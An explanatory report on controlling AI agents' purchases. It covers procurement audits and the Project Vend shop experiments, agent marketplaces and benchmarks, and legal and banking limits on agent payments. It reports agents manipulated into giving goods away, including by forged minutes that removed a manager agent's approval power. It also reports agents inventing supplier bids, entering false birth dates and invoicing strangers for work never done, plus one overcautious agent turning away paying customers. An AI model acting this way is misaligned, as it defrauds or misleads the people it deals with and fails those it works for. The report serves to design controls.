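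Many people who split purchases may not mean to cheat. VA OIG's *Review of Potential Misuse of Purchase Cards* (2017) describes staff who kept buying restroom supplies from the same seller after the contract expired, making 18 split purchases worth about $73,000. According to VA OIG, the cardholders did not clearly understand what a split purchase was. Approving officials didn't question the orders because they looked like the routine ones staff had placed for years. Approvers could overlook an agent's monthly order for paper for the same reason.

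Software finds possible split purchases easily but produces false alarms. In its first audit, GAO searched for cases where a cardholder made several purchases from the same seller on the same day. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes a review of VA's cards that flagged some 226,000 potential split purchases, worth more than $560 million. The flags alone don't establish that this money was misspent. In its second audit, GAO investigated seven suspicious cases and found that none was a split made to avoid the rules. In one, a cardholder had paid the same firm twice in a day for repairs to two different homes.

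Approving officials can also have too many people to watch. GAO's *Purchase Cards* found three officials at the Department of Homeland Security who each oversaw more than 30 cardholders, although its audit guide recommends no more than seven. With AI agents, the number of orders probably matters more than the number of agents, since one agent can place as many orders as 30 employees.

### Bunching below a limit

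An auditor can sometimes detect that staff are avoiding a spending limit without identifying any of the purchases involved. Without a limit, the number of purchases usually changes smoothly with price. If staff are shrinking or splitting orders to stay under a $50 limit, there will be more purchases than expected just below $50 and fewer just above it, a pattern economists call bunching.

To measure it, they fit a smooth curve to the purchases well away from the limit and use it to predict how many should lie close to it. The excess is

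E = purchases recorded − purchases predicted.

The table uses invented figures for a company that requires approval above $50.

| Price | Purchases predicted | Purchases recorded | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 to $45 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| $45 to $50 | 45 | 80 | +35 |
| $50 to $55 | 40 | 12 | −28 |
| $55 to $60 | 36 | 30 | −6 |

There are 35 extra purchases just under the limit and 34 missing just above it. These numbers would fit staff having trimmed about 35 orders, perhaps by leaving out an item. Splitting orders would add more purchases below the limit than it removed above it, because a single $90 order becomes two $45 orders.

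Purchases can bunch just below a $50 limit even when nobody is trying to evade it. Sellers like prices such as $49.99, and a careful employee may choose a $48 chair over a $52 one because the cheaper one is good enough. The best evidence therefore comes from a change in the rules. If the bunching appears only after the employer introduces the limit, sellers' pricing is a less likely explanation.

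Palguta and Pertold (2017) used such a change to study public contracts in the Czech Republic. New rules let officials choose which firms could compete for contracts below certain values, so officials knew how large a contract they could steer. Contracts then bunched just below those values, and the suspicious ones went more often to firms whose owners could remain anonymous.

Economists disagree about how much this bunching costs. Szucs found that letting Hungarian officials award contracts of low expected value without an open auction led to higher prices and less productive contractors. Carril found bunching in US federal contracts too, but concluded that the waste prevented by the stricter rules was small compared with the cost of complying with them. The studies are easier to reconcile if one considers what the rules require above the limit, because staying below it may raise prices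 when it lets officials avoid an auction but may cost the public nothing when it only spares them a form.

These purchases were mostly far larger than an order for a box of paper, so their effects on price don't carry over to the office, but the same method can be used there. A company whose agents place hundreds of orders can plot the order prices around each limit. It can also review a few orders below the limit at random, so that staying under it doesn't guarantee avoiding review.

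### The cost of tight control

The audits measure what weak controls let through, but they provide little information about purchases that strict controls delay or make more expensive. Bandiera, Best and colleagues tested for these effects in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2020), a field experiment with 600 procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan. The officers bought supplies for government offices, and a separate official had to approve the spending before the seller got paid.

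The researchers randomly gave some officers more authority relative to the official who monitored them, some the chance to earn a bonus for good performance, some both, and some neither. Random assignment makes this comparison much better evidence of cause and effect than the fraud survey.

Giving officers more authority without bonuses reduced the prices they paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to put off approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall but lowered prices where the monitor approved purchases promptly, probably because a bonus does little when an officer's main problem is the monitor's delay.

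VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the study, suggests that checks before purchase do more harm than good in many places, and that governments should allow more freedom and audit purchases rigorously afterwards. This is plausible for routine goods with a market price, but less so for orders that nobody can undo, such as one sent to a stranger's address.

The result also depends on who gets the extra freedom. Punjab's officers knew their local sellers and could use their freedom to buy better. An agent with no spending limit wouldn't necessarily find cheaper paper, and most of the agents that Fan and colleagues tested did not bargain down the price of repeat orders. The finding about the monitor is more useful to an office. If a manager answers approval requests only on Fridays instead of within minutes, the delay may cost the office more than the agent's mistakes do.

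In February 2025, the US government did nearly the opposite of the Punjab experiment. Agencies cut the limit on many employees' cards to $1, and an executive order froze most agency cards for 30 days, with exceptions for disaster relief and other critical services. A $1 limit prevents nearly all card fraud because it blocks nearly all purchases. Staff at federal laboratories and elsewhere told reporters that they could no longer buy routine supplies.

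Figures from the 2017 audit allow a rough comparison between the savings from purchase cards and the losses from improper purchases. GAO cites a GSA estimate that the cards save the government about $1.7 billion a year in administrative costs compared with paper-based buying, or about $87 for each of 19.5 million purchases. The average purchase below the $3,000 threshold was about $468. If 2% of such purchases are improper and the government loses the full price every time, it loses about $9 per purchase.

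GSA runs the card programme and has an interest in a high estimate of its savings. But on these figures, abolishing the cards would not save money unless the estimate is nearly ten times too high. If processing an order the old way really costs $87, ordering a $46 box of paper costs more than the paper itself.

### From cardholders to agents

Most of the frauds in the ACFE survey depended on an employee who wanted money or goods. An agent doesn't have that motive, so the survey's typical loss of $104,000 is a poor forecast of the losses an agent would cause. The improper purchases in the 2017 audit are a closer comparison, since they came mainly from mistakes and missing records.

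Other people still have motives to commit fraud. An employee can ask the agent to buy something for personal use and blame the software if anyone notices. A supplier who once had to bribe a buyer may now be able to influence the purchase by rewriting a product description. Separation of duties therefore has to cover the agent and everyone who can instruct it or change its limits.

Agents may also split purchases, even without a motive to steal. If the card declines a $58 order for paper, an agent trying to finish its task may well place two $29 orders instead. The people who bought restroom supplies for VA did something similar without understanding the rule. The running total of recent orders that the office keeps for its approval threshold would also catch these split orders, provided it covers every shop. The search for same-day purchases from one seller would miss an agent that bought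 half the paper on Monday and half on Tuesday.

Monthly reviews are much less useful for agents because agents can spend so quickly. At the Forest Service, in a separate case from the tyre charges, an employee embezzled $642,000 by writing about 180 cheques over six years. That is two or three a month, so a proper monthly review could have caught the fraud early. A faulty agent could place 180 orders in an afternoon. An agent's limit therefore has to stop the spending as it happens, and a review can deal with what gets through.

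Records should be much better with agents, at least up to the moment of payment, because software can save the request, cart, approval and receipt for every order without an employee having to remember. This could prevent most of the failures behind the 22% in the 2017 audit. The office should still keep its own copies, because one bank in that audit had deleted approval histories after two years, although agencies needed them for three.

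Like a signed mandate, those records do not cover delivery. In both federal audits, around three purchases in ten had no proof of independent receipt, and using an agent does not by itself improve that figure. GAO suggested that agencies could require independent receipt only above a minimum amount, which is sensible for a large organisation. In a small office that gets two parcels a week, it is probably simpler to check them all.

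An employee who expects a surprise audit has a good reason to behave, because employees caught committing fraud often lose their jobs. ACFE's investigators reported that employers dismissed 68% of culprits. The threat of dismissal doesn't work on an agent, so surprise audits can find its mistakes but probably won't discourage them. If part of the audits' apparent benefit in the fraud survey came from deterrence, audits of agents won't have that part. The office can partly make up for this by auditing the people who use the agent, since they can be dismissed.

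The office may also get fewer tips about suspicious purchases. Employees notice when a coworker has three new cameras and no obvious use for them, but no one works beside an agent in person. Suppliers and the people who open parcels may be the only ones who notice something odd, so they should know whom to tell.

Agents differ most from employees when an employer runs many copies of the same agent. Forty employees who buy paper for forty offices will make different mistakes on different days, but forty copies of one agent may all misread the same product page on the same morning and each order a $46 box that doesn't fit any of the printers. Every order is within its own $50 limit, but together they cost $1,840. A limit on each card can't prevent this, so the company also needs a limit on the copies' combined spending. It could also let one office's agent place a new kind of order first, and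 allow the other 39 to order after somebody has checked the delivery.

When copies of an agent all make the same mistake, it is easier to correct than mistakes made by people, because a corrected rule can reach every copy at once. Retraining forty people takes weeks, and some will forget. A bad rule can spread just as quickly, so changing the limits for all forty agents should require a second person's approval, even if none of the individual orders does.

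Using the same model to check the orders is a poor substitute for that second person. The buyer and the checker may misread the product page in the same way, and the checker will then approve the mistake. This can happen without the collusion that two dishonest employees would need. A price comparison in ordinary code, a different model or a person inspecting the delivered goods is more likely to catch the mistake.

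## What happened when agents traded real goods?

Since 2025, several companies have given AI agents real money and let them buy, sell or run a shop. In one experiment, a model managed another copy of itself, which is similar to having a model check its own orders. Most of the organisers sell AI models or agent software, and each test involved only a few agents in unusual conditions, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

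### A shop in Anthropic's office

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend. The shop had a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It also wrote emails to wholesalers, but these went only to Andon Labs, which supplied the goods and restocked the shop.

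The agent's instructions included some limits on its purchases. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes a warning that the agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The instructions also said that the inventory held about 30 of each product, and that orders should not be "excessively larger than this". A quantity limit keeps spending low for drinks but not for expensive goods. Thirty cans at $1 each cost $30, while thirty metal cubes at $60 each would cost $1,800.

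The shop's biggest loss came from metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others made similar requests. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and it bought a large number that it sold for less than it had paid. A budget cap would have limited how many cubes it could buy, but checkout software that rejected any price below cost would have prevented the loss on each one.

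Customers also talked the agent into discounts and free items. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. The agent announced a plan to end discount codes, then started offering them again within days.

The same agent refused requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances. These refusals were evidently a poor predictor of how well it would manage money.

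### A manager built from the same model

For the second phase, Anthropic moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), the shop's results improved considerably, and by the end few weeks had a negative profit margin. The agent could now see what each item had cost and use a web browser to compare suppliers. It still had no way to pay, and a person checked every purchase, so the results don't show how well it would have bought goods on its own.

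Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to required procedures. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent had to research the price and delivery time before replying. It could also use a payment link to collect the customer's money before ordering. Collecting payment first is useful for unusual requests because the shop isn't left with an item nobody will pay for. An office could do something similar by charging special orders to the budget of the department that asks for them.

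Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive. It set targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. One of its jobs was to stop the shopkeeper from being so generous.

| Form of generosity | Change after the manager arrived |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down about 80% |
| Items given away | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The improvements in the first two rows may not have saved money overall, because a refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it. Suppose a shop sells $10 items and gives 100 discounts of 25% and 10 full refunds, which cost it $350 in revenue. If it cuts the discounts to 20 but gives 30 refunds, it still loses $350. Anthropic suspects that the business may have started making money despite the manager.

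The manager refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers, but granted about eight times as many, or 89% of the total. If every request had deserved a refusal, it would have caught 11% of the mistakes, compared with 20% for the tired human reviewer in the earlier example. Some of the requests were probably reasonable, so its true detection rate may have been higher. The requests also concerned customers' payments rather than purchases from suppliers.

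An employee asked the agent to agree on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. The manager agent called the idea "brilliant" and proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 per pound, or $260 in total. This second approval added nothing, because neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. They dropped the plan only when another employee told them about the law.

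Anthropic says the two agents shared many blind spots because they used the same underlying model. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't try a manager built from a different model, so it can't show how much that would have helped. The manager's role may have mattered too. It had sales targets and chatted with the shopkeeper at length, sometimes all night. OpenAI's Auto-review, which did better in its tests, has the narrower job of deciding whether to block an action. An office that uses a second model should give it a similarly narrow job and not let the buying agent argue with it.

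Several other things changed in the same period, including the instructions, which improved. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing the agent for deals. Anthropic then took the shop to people who had not tried to bargain with it before.

### The Wall Street Journal's machine

In November 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a version of the shop in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where it ran for three weeks. The journalist Joanna Stern described the results in an article republished by To Vima. The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator attached. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern had to receive the goods, stock the shelves and record the inventory.

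At first a person had to approve the agent's orders, but later it could place orders of up to $80 on its own, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. The agent, again using Sonnet 3.7, initially told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". After nearly 70 journalists joined the chat, it bought one for "marketing purposes", along with bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away.

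The journalists used ordinary persuasion. Over more than 140 messages, one drew the agent into a role in which charging for goods seemed wrong. Another invented a company rule and said the agent was breaking it, and the agent cut every price to zero.

A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person approved the order or nothing enforced the limit. Even an enforced limit would not have stopped the agent from giving away goods it already had. An agent that can resell, return or give away supplies needs separate limits on those actions.

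The agent had lost more than $1,000 by the time it had given these items away. AI Incident Database's copy of the same article, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), gives the loss as hundreds of dollars in its headline, perhaps because the newspaper returned the console. The fish or the wine would have been much harder to return.

After a week, Anthropic switched the shopkeeper agent to Sonnet 4.5 and added the AI manager. The two agents resisted price cuts and special requests for a while. Then a journalist produced forged company documents, including minutes in which a board suspended the manager's power to approve decisions. The shopkeeper told the manager about the suspension, the manager eventually accepted it, and everything became free again.

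Something similar had happened in Anthropic's office. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee convinced the agent, without evidence, that a whole department had voted one way. The agent eventually announced that a member of staff was now the chief executive, and the organisers had to step in.

In both cases, people got around the approval step by changing who had the authority to approve. An office should keep the record of who can approve in software that the agent can't edit, and accept changes only from a logged-in manager. A digital signature would have exposed the forged minutes, because the journalist didn't have the board's private key. Asking the model to judge whether a document looks official gives much weaker protection.

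This was one machine, and its customers were journalists who were trying to break it. Anthropic said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions it offers to customers, and suggested that the long conversations had made the model more likely to lose track of its goals. An agent that nobody is trying to trick would probably do better, but if an office agent takes requests from all staff, some of them are likely to test it.

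### Sixty-nine agents with $100 each

The next experiment had agents on both sides of each sale. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for second-hand goods that the company ran for a week in December 2025. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend. The agents advertised items, bargained and closed deals on Slack without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic adds that it doesn't think people should use agents this way in the real world.

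The agents made 186 deals, together worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each on average. The employees then met and exchanged the goods, which included a broken folding bicycle and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had matched his taste closely, but it had no information about what he owned. The purchase broke no rule, but quickly asking him for approval would almost certainly have prevented it, as would giving the agent a list of his belongings.

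Anthropic also ran three copies of the market without exchanging any goods. In two of the four markets, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the difference the stronger model made.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About two more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
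| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 for Opus, 4.06 for Haiku |

The average item cost $20.05, so a buyer with the weaker model paid an extra 12% or so of that price. The price differences were statistically significant, but Anthropic warns that its estimates of them may be too high because the agents chose which deals to make. In one case, an Opus agent sold the broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

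Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They gave the deals almost identical fairness ratings and showed no clear preference when they ranked the results of each market. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a gap that could easily be due to chance. An office therefore can't rely on staff complaints to reveal that its agent pays too much.

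Instructions on how to bargain mattered less than the model. Agents told to bargain hard paid $0.56 more on average, a difference too small and uncertain to mean anything. One agent looking for a bicycle said in its advertisement that it could spend up to $100. Because an agent can reveal its budget without anyone trying to extract it, the instructions should say which figures are private.

The participants were volunteers from one company who knew one another and handed over the goods in person, so the market had no fake shops, delivery fees or lost parcels. The 12% gap matters little for an office that buys paper at a fixed price. It would matter more for a large order of chairs, where the seller may also have an agent.

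### Shops and a café

Andon Labs moved from vending machines to full-sized shops and cafés within about a year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent called Luna had a three-year lease, a $100,000 budget and a corporate credit card, according to NDTV's *Andon Market*.

An AI agent running a shop soon bought too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). A $100,000 budget cap can't prevent this kind of mistake, because a $500 candle order would use only 0.5% of it. The shop needed a smaller limit for each kind of product, with each new order based on how much of the last one had sold.

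Luna also found a way to stock goods at lower risk. *On Running a Real Business*, written from the agent's point of view 13 days after the shop opened, mentions consignment deals. In these deals, a shop normally pays the supplier only after an item sells and can return whatever doesn't sell, so the main risk is that unsold stock takes up shelf space.

According to the same account, revenue was growing. But in September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a report in which a visitor found no customers and the shop was losing money fast. Those losses could be due to rent, wages or location, so they are weak evidence of how well the agent bought its stock.

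In August 2026, Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. An agent could forget a spending rule in the same way if the rule exists only in its notes.

In Stockholm, Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona a café, a budget and full authority to run it. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers the first two weeks favourably, at least in its headline. But Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon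 Labs' description of a "Hall of Shame" shelf where the baristas displayed such purchases.

Business Today (2026) reports repeated over-ordering, including a delivery of 3,000 disposable gloves. A supplier would see nothing strange in a café ordering eggs, tomatoes or gloves, and the orders may not have been expensive. The café's staff could have spotted the mistakes immediately. It would make sense to ask the person who will use a product before ordering it for the first time, even if someone else controls the budget.

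Mona also worked in 30-minute cycles, and a visitor who emailed it got no reply before he left. A supplier may pack a wrong order within half an hour of a barista noticing the mistake, so staff need a way to cancel orders without going through the agent.

These stories come from two businesses, and people retell strange orders more often than sensible ones. But they show that agents were still over-ordering in 2026, at businesses where nobody was trying to trick them.

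### Results from newer models

The models that ran the vending machines in 2025 are now old. Andon Labs tracks progress with *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which no real goods or money change hands. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, bargain, and deal with late deliveries and refund requests. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or change the terms after making an offer.

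| Model | Average balance after a simulated year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 |

These results date from September 2026, and each is an average of five runs. The best score had risen by about $822 a month. Andon Labs says the leading models worked steadily throughout the year and found good prices. The first office shopkeeper did both badly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best score.

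An agent can increase its balance without respecting its limits. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It made money partly through this dishonesty, whereas the Claude agents of 2025 lost money by being too generous. A discount won with an invented bid would pass a price check, so an office should keep its agent's messages to suppliers and read some of them, especially after an unusually good deal.

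Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on 5 December 2026, tested three of the newest models with real money. Each model started five businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, says every business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Average loss per business | Largest loss | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $254 | 0 |
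| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $503 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $311 | 1 |

Together they lost $2,742 of their $15,000, not counting the cost of running the models. Most of the sales were of services or printed documents, and advertising was a major expense, so the losses don't measure how well the models buy supplies. Three days is also a very short time to make a new business profitable.

The models' behaviour is more relevant to purchase control than their profits. Astra lost the least money because it was the least active. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf and asked for human help 21 times. It also turned away paying customers because it read a 24-hour delivery rule too literally. An office agent this cautious would rarely waste money, but it might fail to buy supplies the office needs, such as printer paper.

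Neon needed less help, partly because it was willing to make things up. It twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do. A shop that asks buyers to type in a date of birth therefore can't assume an agent will give a true one, and whether it does may depend on the model.

An earlier test with real money went much worse, even though the agents spent little. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each had $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Together they spent about $360 on real transactions, or 17% of their $2,100, but they sent strangers $12,431 in invoices. Most of that came from one agent, based on Qwen 3.8. After email providers blocked its messages, it billed people for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices.

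A spending cap doesn't limit the money an agent asks other people to pay. An agent that only buys supplies should therefore have no access to the office's invoicing system and should be able to email only approved suppliers.

The seven agents also used about $2,800 of computing, nearly eight times what they spent on transactions. An agent that occasionally orders a box of paper will use far less than one that tries to run a business for three days. But the model provider bills the office's account, not the agent's card, so the office needs a separate limit on that account.

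## How far do shoppers, shops and banks let agents pay?

The organisers of these experiments gave their agents money, accounts and cards. But for an ordinary shopper's agent to buy something, the company that runs the agent has to let it pay, the shop has to let it shop there, and the bank has to approve the charge. At the end of 2026, any of these companies might refuse or insist that a person confirm the purchase.

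### AI companies

In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy a product without leaving a ChatGPT conversation. The shop remained the merchant of record, the business that makes the sale and is responsible for it. In March 2026, OpenAI narrowed its plans to having ChatGPT help people find products, leaving checkout to the shops. According to AAIF, the change came because merchants had spent years building their own systems, and new protocols have to work with those systems.

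That reason is plausible because a shop's own checkout already handles its discounts, loyalty points and fraud checks, and moving the sale into ChatGPT means rebuilding them. But AAIF's working group on commerce has a chair from Shopify and a co-chair from OpenAI, so its account may be generous. Weak demand could also have contributed.

The change made ChatGPT's shopping easier to control because an agent that only finds products cannot buy the wrong one. Operator was able to spend $31.43 of Fowler's money on an egg order because it could make purchases as well as recommend products.

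OpenAI returned to payments in June 2026 through its arrangement with Visa. According to Global News, Visa said the service would have spending limits and mandatory approval, in addition to the list of approved retailers. When a person has to approve every order, the spending limit matters mainly if the customer taps "approve" without reading or ChatGPT fails to request approval. In tests published in July, two of OpenAI's models failed to request approval before 2% of financial transactions. Combining these controls is cautious, but it removes much of the convenience of using an agent to buy cheap, routine goods, for which a careful review isn't worth the effort.

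Meta made a similar choice with Muse, which also leaves the final approval to the user.

Payment companies have been more willing to let agents buy alone. Mastercard's virtual card and Stripe's Link both allow it if the owner agrees. This is probably because payment companies earn money from each purchase, while the AI company gets the complaints when its agent buys the wrong thing. Phil Bruno, an executive at the payments company ACI Worldwide, told Sataua that the card companies' efforts were a "land grab" and that whoever sets the standards could keep the resulting commerce for decades. That would give card companies another reason to offer unattended payment before many customers want it.

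Google and Amazon also offer a narrower kind of automatic purchase. The shopper picks a product and a target price, and the order can go ahead once the price falls that far. Because the shopper has already chosen the product, the main remaining risk is bad timing. For example, if the office asks for its usual $46 paper at $40, the price may drop in a week when the cupboard already holds six boxes.

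### Shops that block agents

Many shops unintentionally block customers' agents with defences meant for malicious bots. AAIF describes a user, Debbie O'Brien, who asks her agent to restock groceries or buy school supplies but has to step in when websites block it. A common obstacle is the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that checks whether a visitor is human.

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Bring Shoppers, but Merchants Must Close the Sale* (2026), based on an interview with a Visa executive, reports that shops have not yet solved the problem of admitting legitimate agents without weakening their fraud controls. Visa sells services for identifying agents, so it has an interest in publicizing the problem, but O'Brien's experience suggests that the problem is real.

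An office should therefore test its agent at each approved shop before relying on it. Buying one cheap item is enough to show whether the agent can reach the site's final page. The office should repeat the test from time to time, because a shop can change its defences without notice.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon has objected to outside agents more directly by suing Perplexity, the AI company that makes the Comet browser. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop in the user's own Amazon account. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains how the Assistant works.

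1. The user asks the Assistant to find or buy something.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser.
3. The user's computer sends the screenshots to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
5. The browser follows the instructions, so Amazon receives requests only from the user's computer.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, and for refusing to stop when Amazon asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Amazon also objected that Comet sent sensitive data to Perplexity's servers. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted an "alarming expansion" of a law Congress had aimed at conduct closer to "breaking and entering", as Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit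 Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports. Perplexity also argued that Amazon wanted to stifle rivals in AI, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

To win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without permission or beyond its permission, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026, a district court found that Amazon would probably succeed. It reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, and that the customers' permission did not change this. The court issued an injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued, but an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, paused the order before it took effect.

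On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. The judges first considered the narrower question of who had accessed Amazon's computers. They read the law as applying to the person who enters a computer system, which here was the user, because the Assistant is a tool. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) emphasises that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. By contrast, in an earlier case that Amazon relied on, a company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

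Because Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, the judges did not have to decide whether a customer can authorise an agent that the shop has forbidden. That question matters more for purchase controls, and it remains open.

Perplexity had compared the Assistant to the Safari browser, which can fill in a buyer's address and payment details. Amazon replied that the Assistant does far more than display a page, and that Perplexity itself had said it behaves like an efficient human shopper. The judges did not choose between these comparisons. Amazon's seems closer to what a shopping agent does, since autofill doesn't choose what to buy. But a tool can make choices and still act for its user, so the comparison doesn't settle who should control access.

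Amazon also argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price or product. The court found this evidence of harm weak and abstract, and was not convinced by Amazon's security concerns. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

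The experiments by Allouah and colleagues support part of Amazon's argument, since a product's position or badge swayed the agents' choices. But the shopper bears most of the loss from a poor choice, and the shopper chose to use the agent. Amazon sells advertising, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer human visitors. In the same experiments, a "Sponsored" tag made agents slightly less likely to choose a product.

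The decision protects some agents better than others. Cooley notes that the result might differ if an AI company had more control over its agent, or if its servers contacted the shop directly. An agent that runs in its provider's data centre may contact the shop this way. The office's agent could therefore do the same shopping as Comet but have a weaker legal position, because it doesn't use the manager's computer.

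Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the decision in place on 10 September, and Amazon then went back to the district court. Its amended complaint said that Perplexity had told the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The August decision depended on how the Assistant reaches Amazon, so new evidence about that could matter a great deal.

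Amazon had also blocked Muse from its store by then. Cancelling the injunction doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents. Amazon can still use technical barriers and set rules in its terms of service, and it may be able to sue over a breach of those terms. An office should check each shop's terms before giving an agent a login, because a shop could close the whole office's account over a breach.

Amazon's complaint about disclosure has some merit even if its legal theory fails. A shop that knows an agent is ordering can ask the customer to confirm an unusual quantity, or refuse to accept a ticked box as proof of age. But it can also refuse every agent, which gives developers a reason to hide theirs. Developers are more likely to identify their agents honestly if shops let identified agents buy at least some things.

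### Banks

An agent can reach a customer's money by logging in to a bank account or by paying with a card. US banks restricted logins first. In October 2026, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents operating in customers' accounts. On 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to accounts or acting on them. *‘You don’t want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that he cited security risks.

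Other large banks took a similar position within a week. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the biggest US banks reject agents that use a customer's login. Outside agents can still see account information, presumably through bank-approved connections, but they cannot move money on their own.

This division makes sense for shopping. An agent that can see recent charges can help the office keep its running total accurate without being able to make transfers. A login that allows transfers exposes the whole account. If the office had $20,000 in the bank, a $400 card limit wouldn't stop an agent with that login from transferring all of it.

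JPMorgan's restriction on cards is more contentious. On 13 November, The Wall Street Journal reported that the bank was also blocking agents from shopping with its credit cards when customers had given them the card number. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS. But on 7 December, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026) cited a report by The Information that JPMorgan was negotiating with leading technology firms to build its cards into their agents.

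| How the agent would pay | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Log in to a JPMorgan account and move money | JPMorgan blocks it |
| Use a Chase card number that the customer supplied | JPMorgan blocks it |
| Use a single-use virtual card from Stripe | Purchases go through, but merchants say they pay more |
| Use a Chase card built into an AI company's agent | JPMorgan is negotiating with technology firms |

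JPMorgan seems to object mainly to how the agent gets the card. Its stated concern about account access was security, and a bare card number raises similar problems. If the office manager's card has a $5,000 credit line, a deceived agent that has the number could spend all of it, even if its instructions set a lower limit. A payment token or virtual card can enforce a lower limit. With an agreed connection, the bank could also see that an agent is paying and apply different fraud checks.

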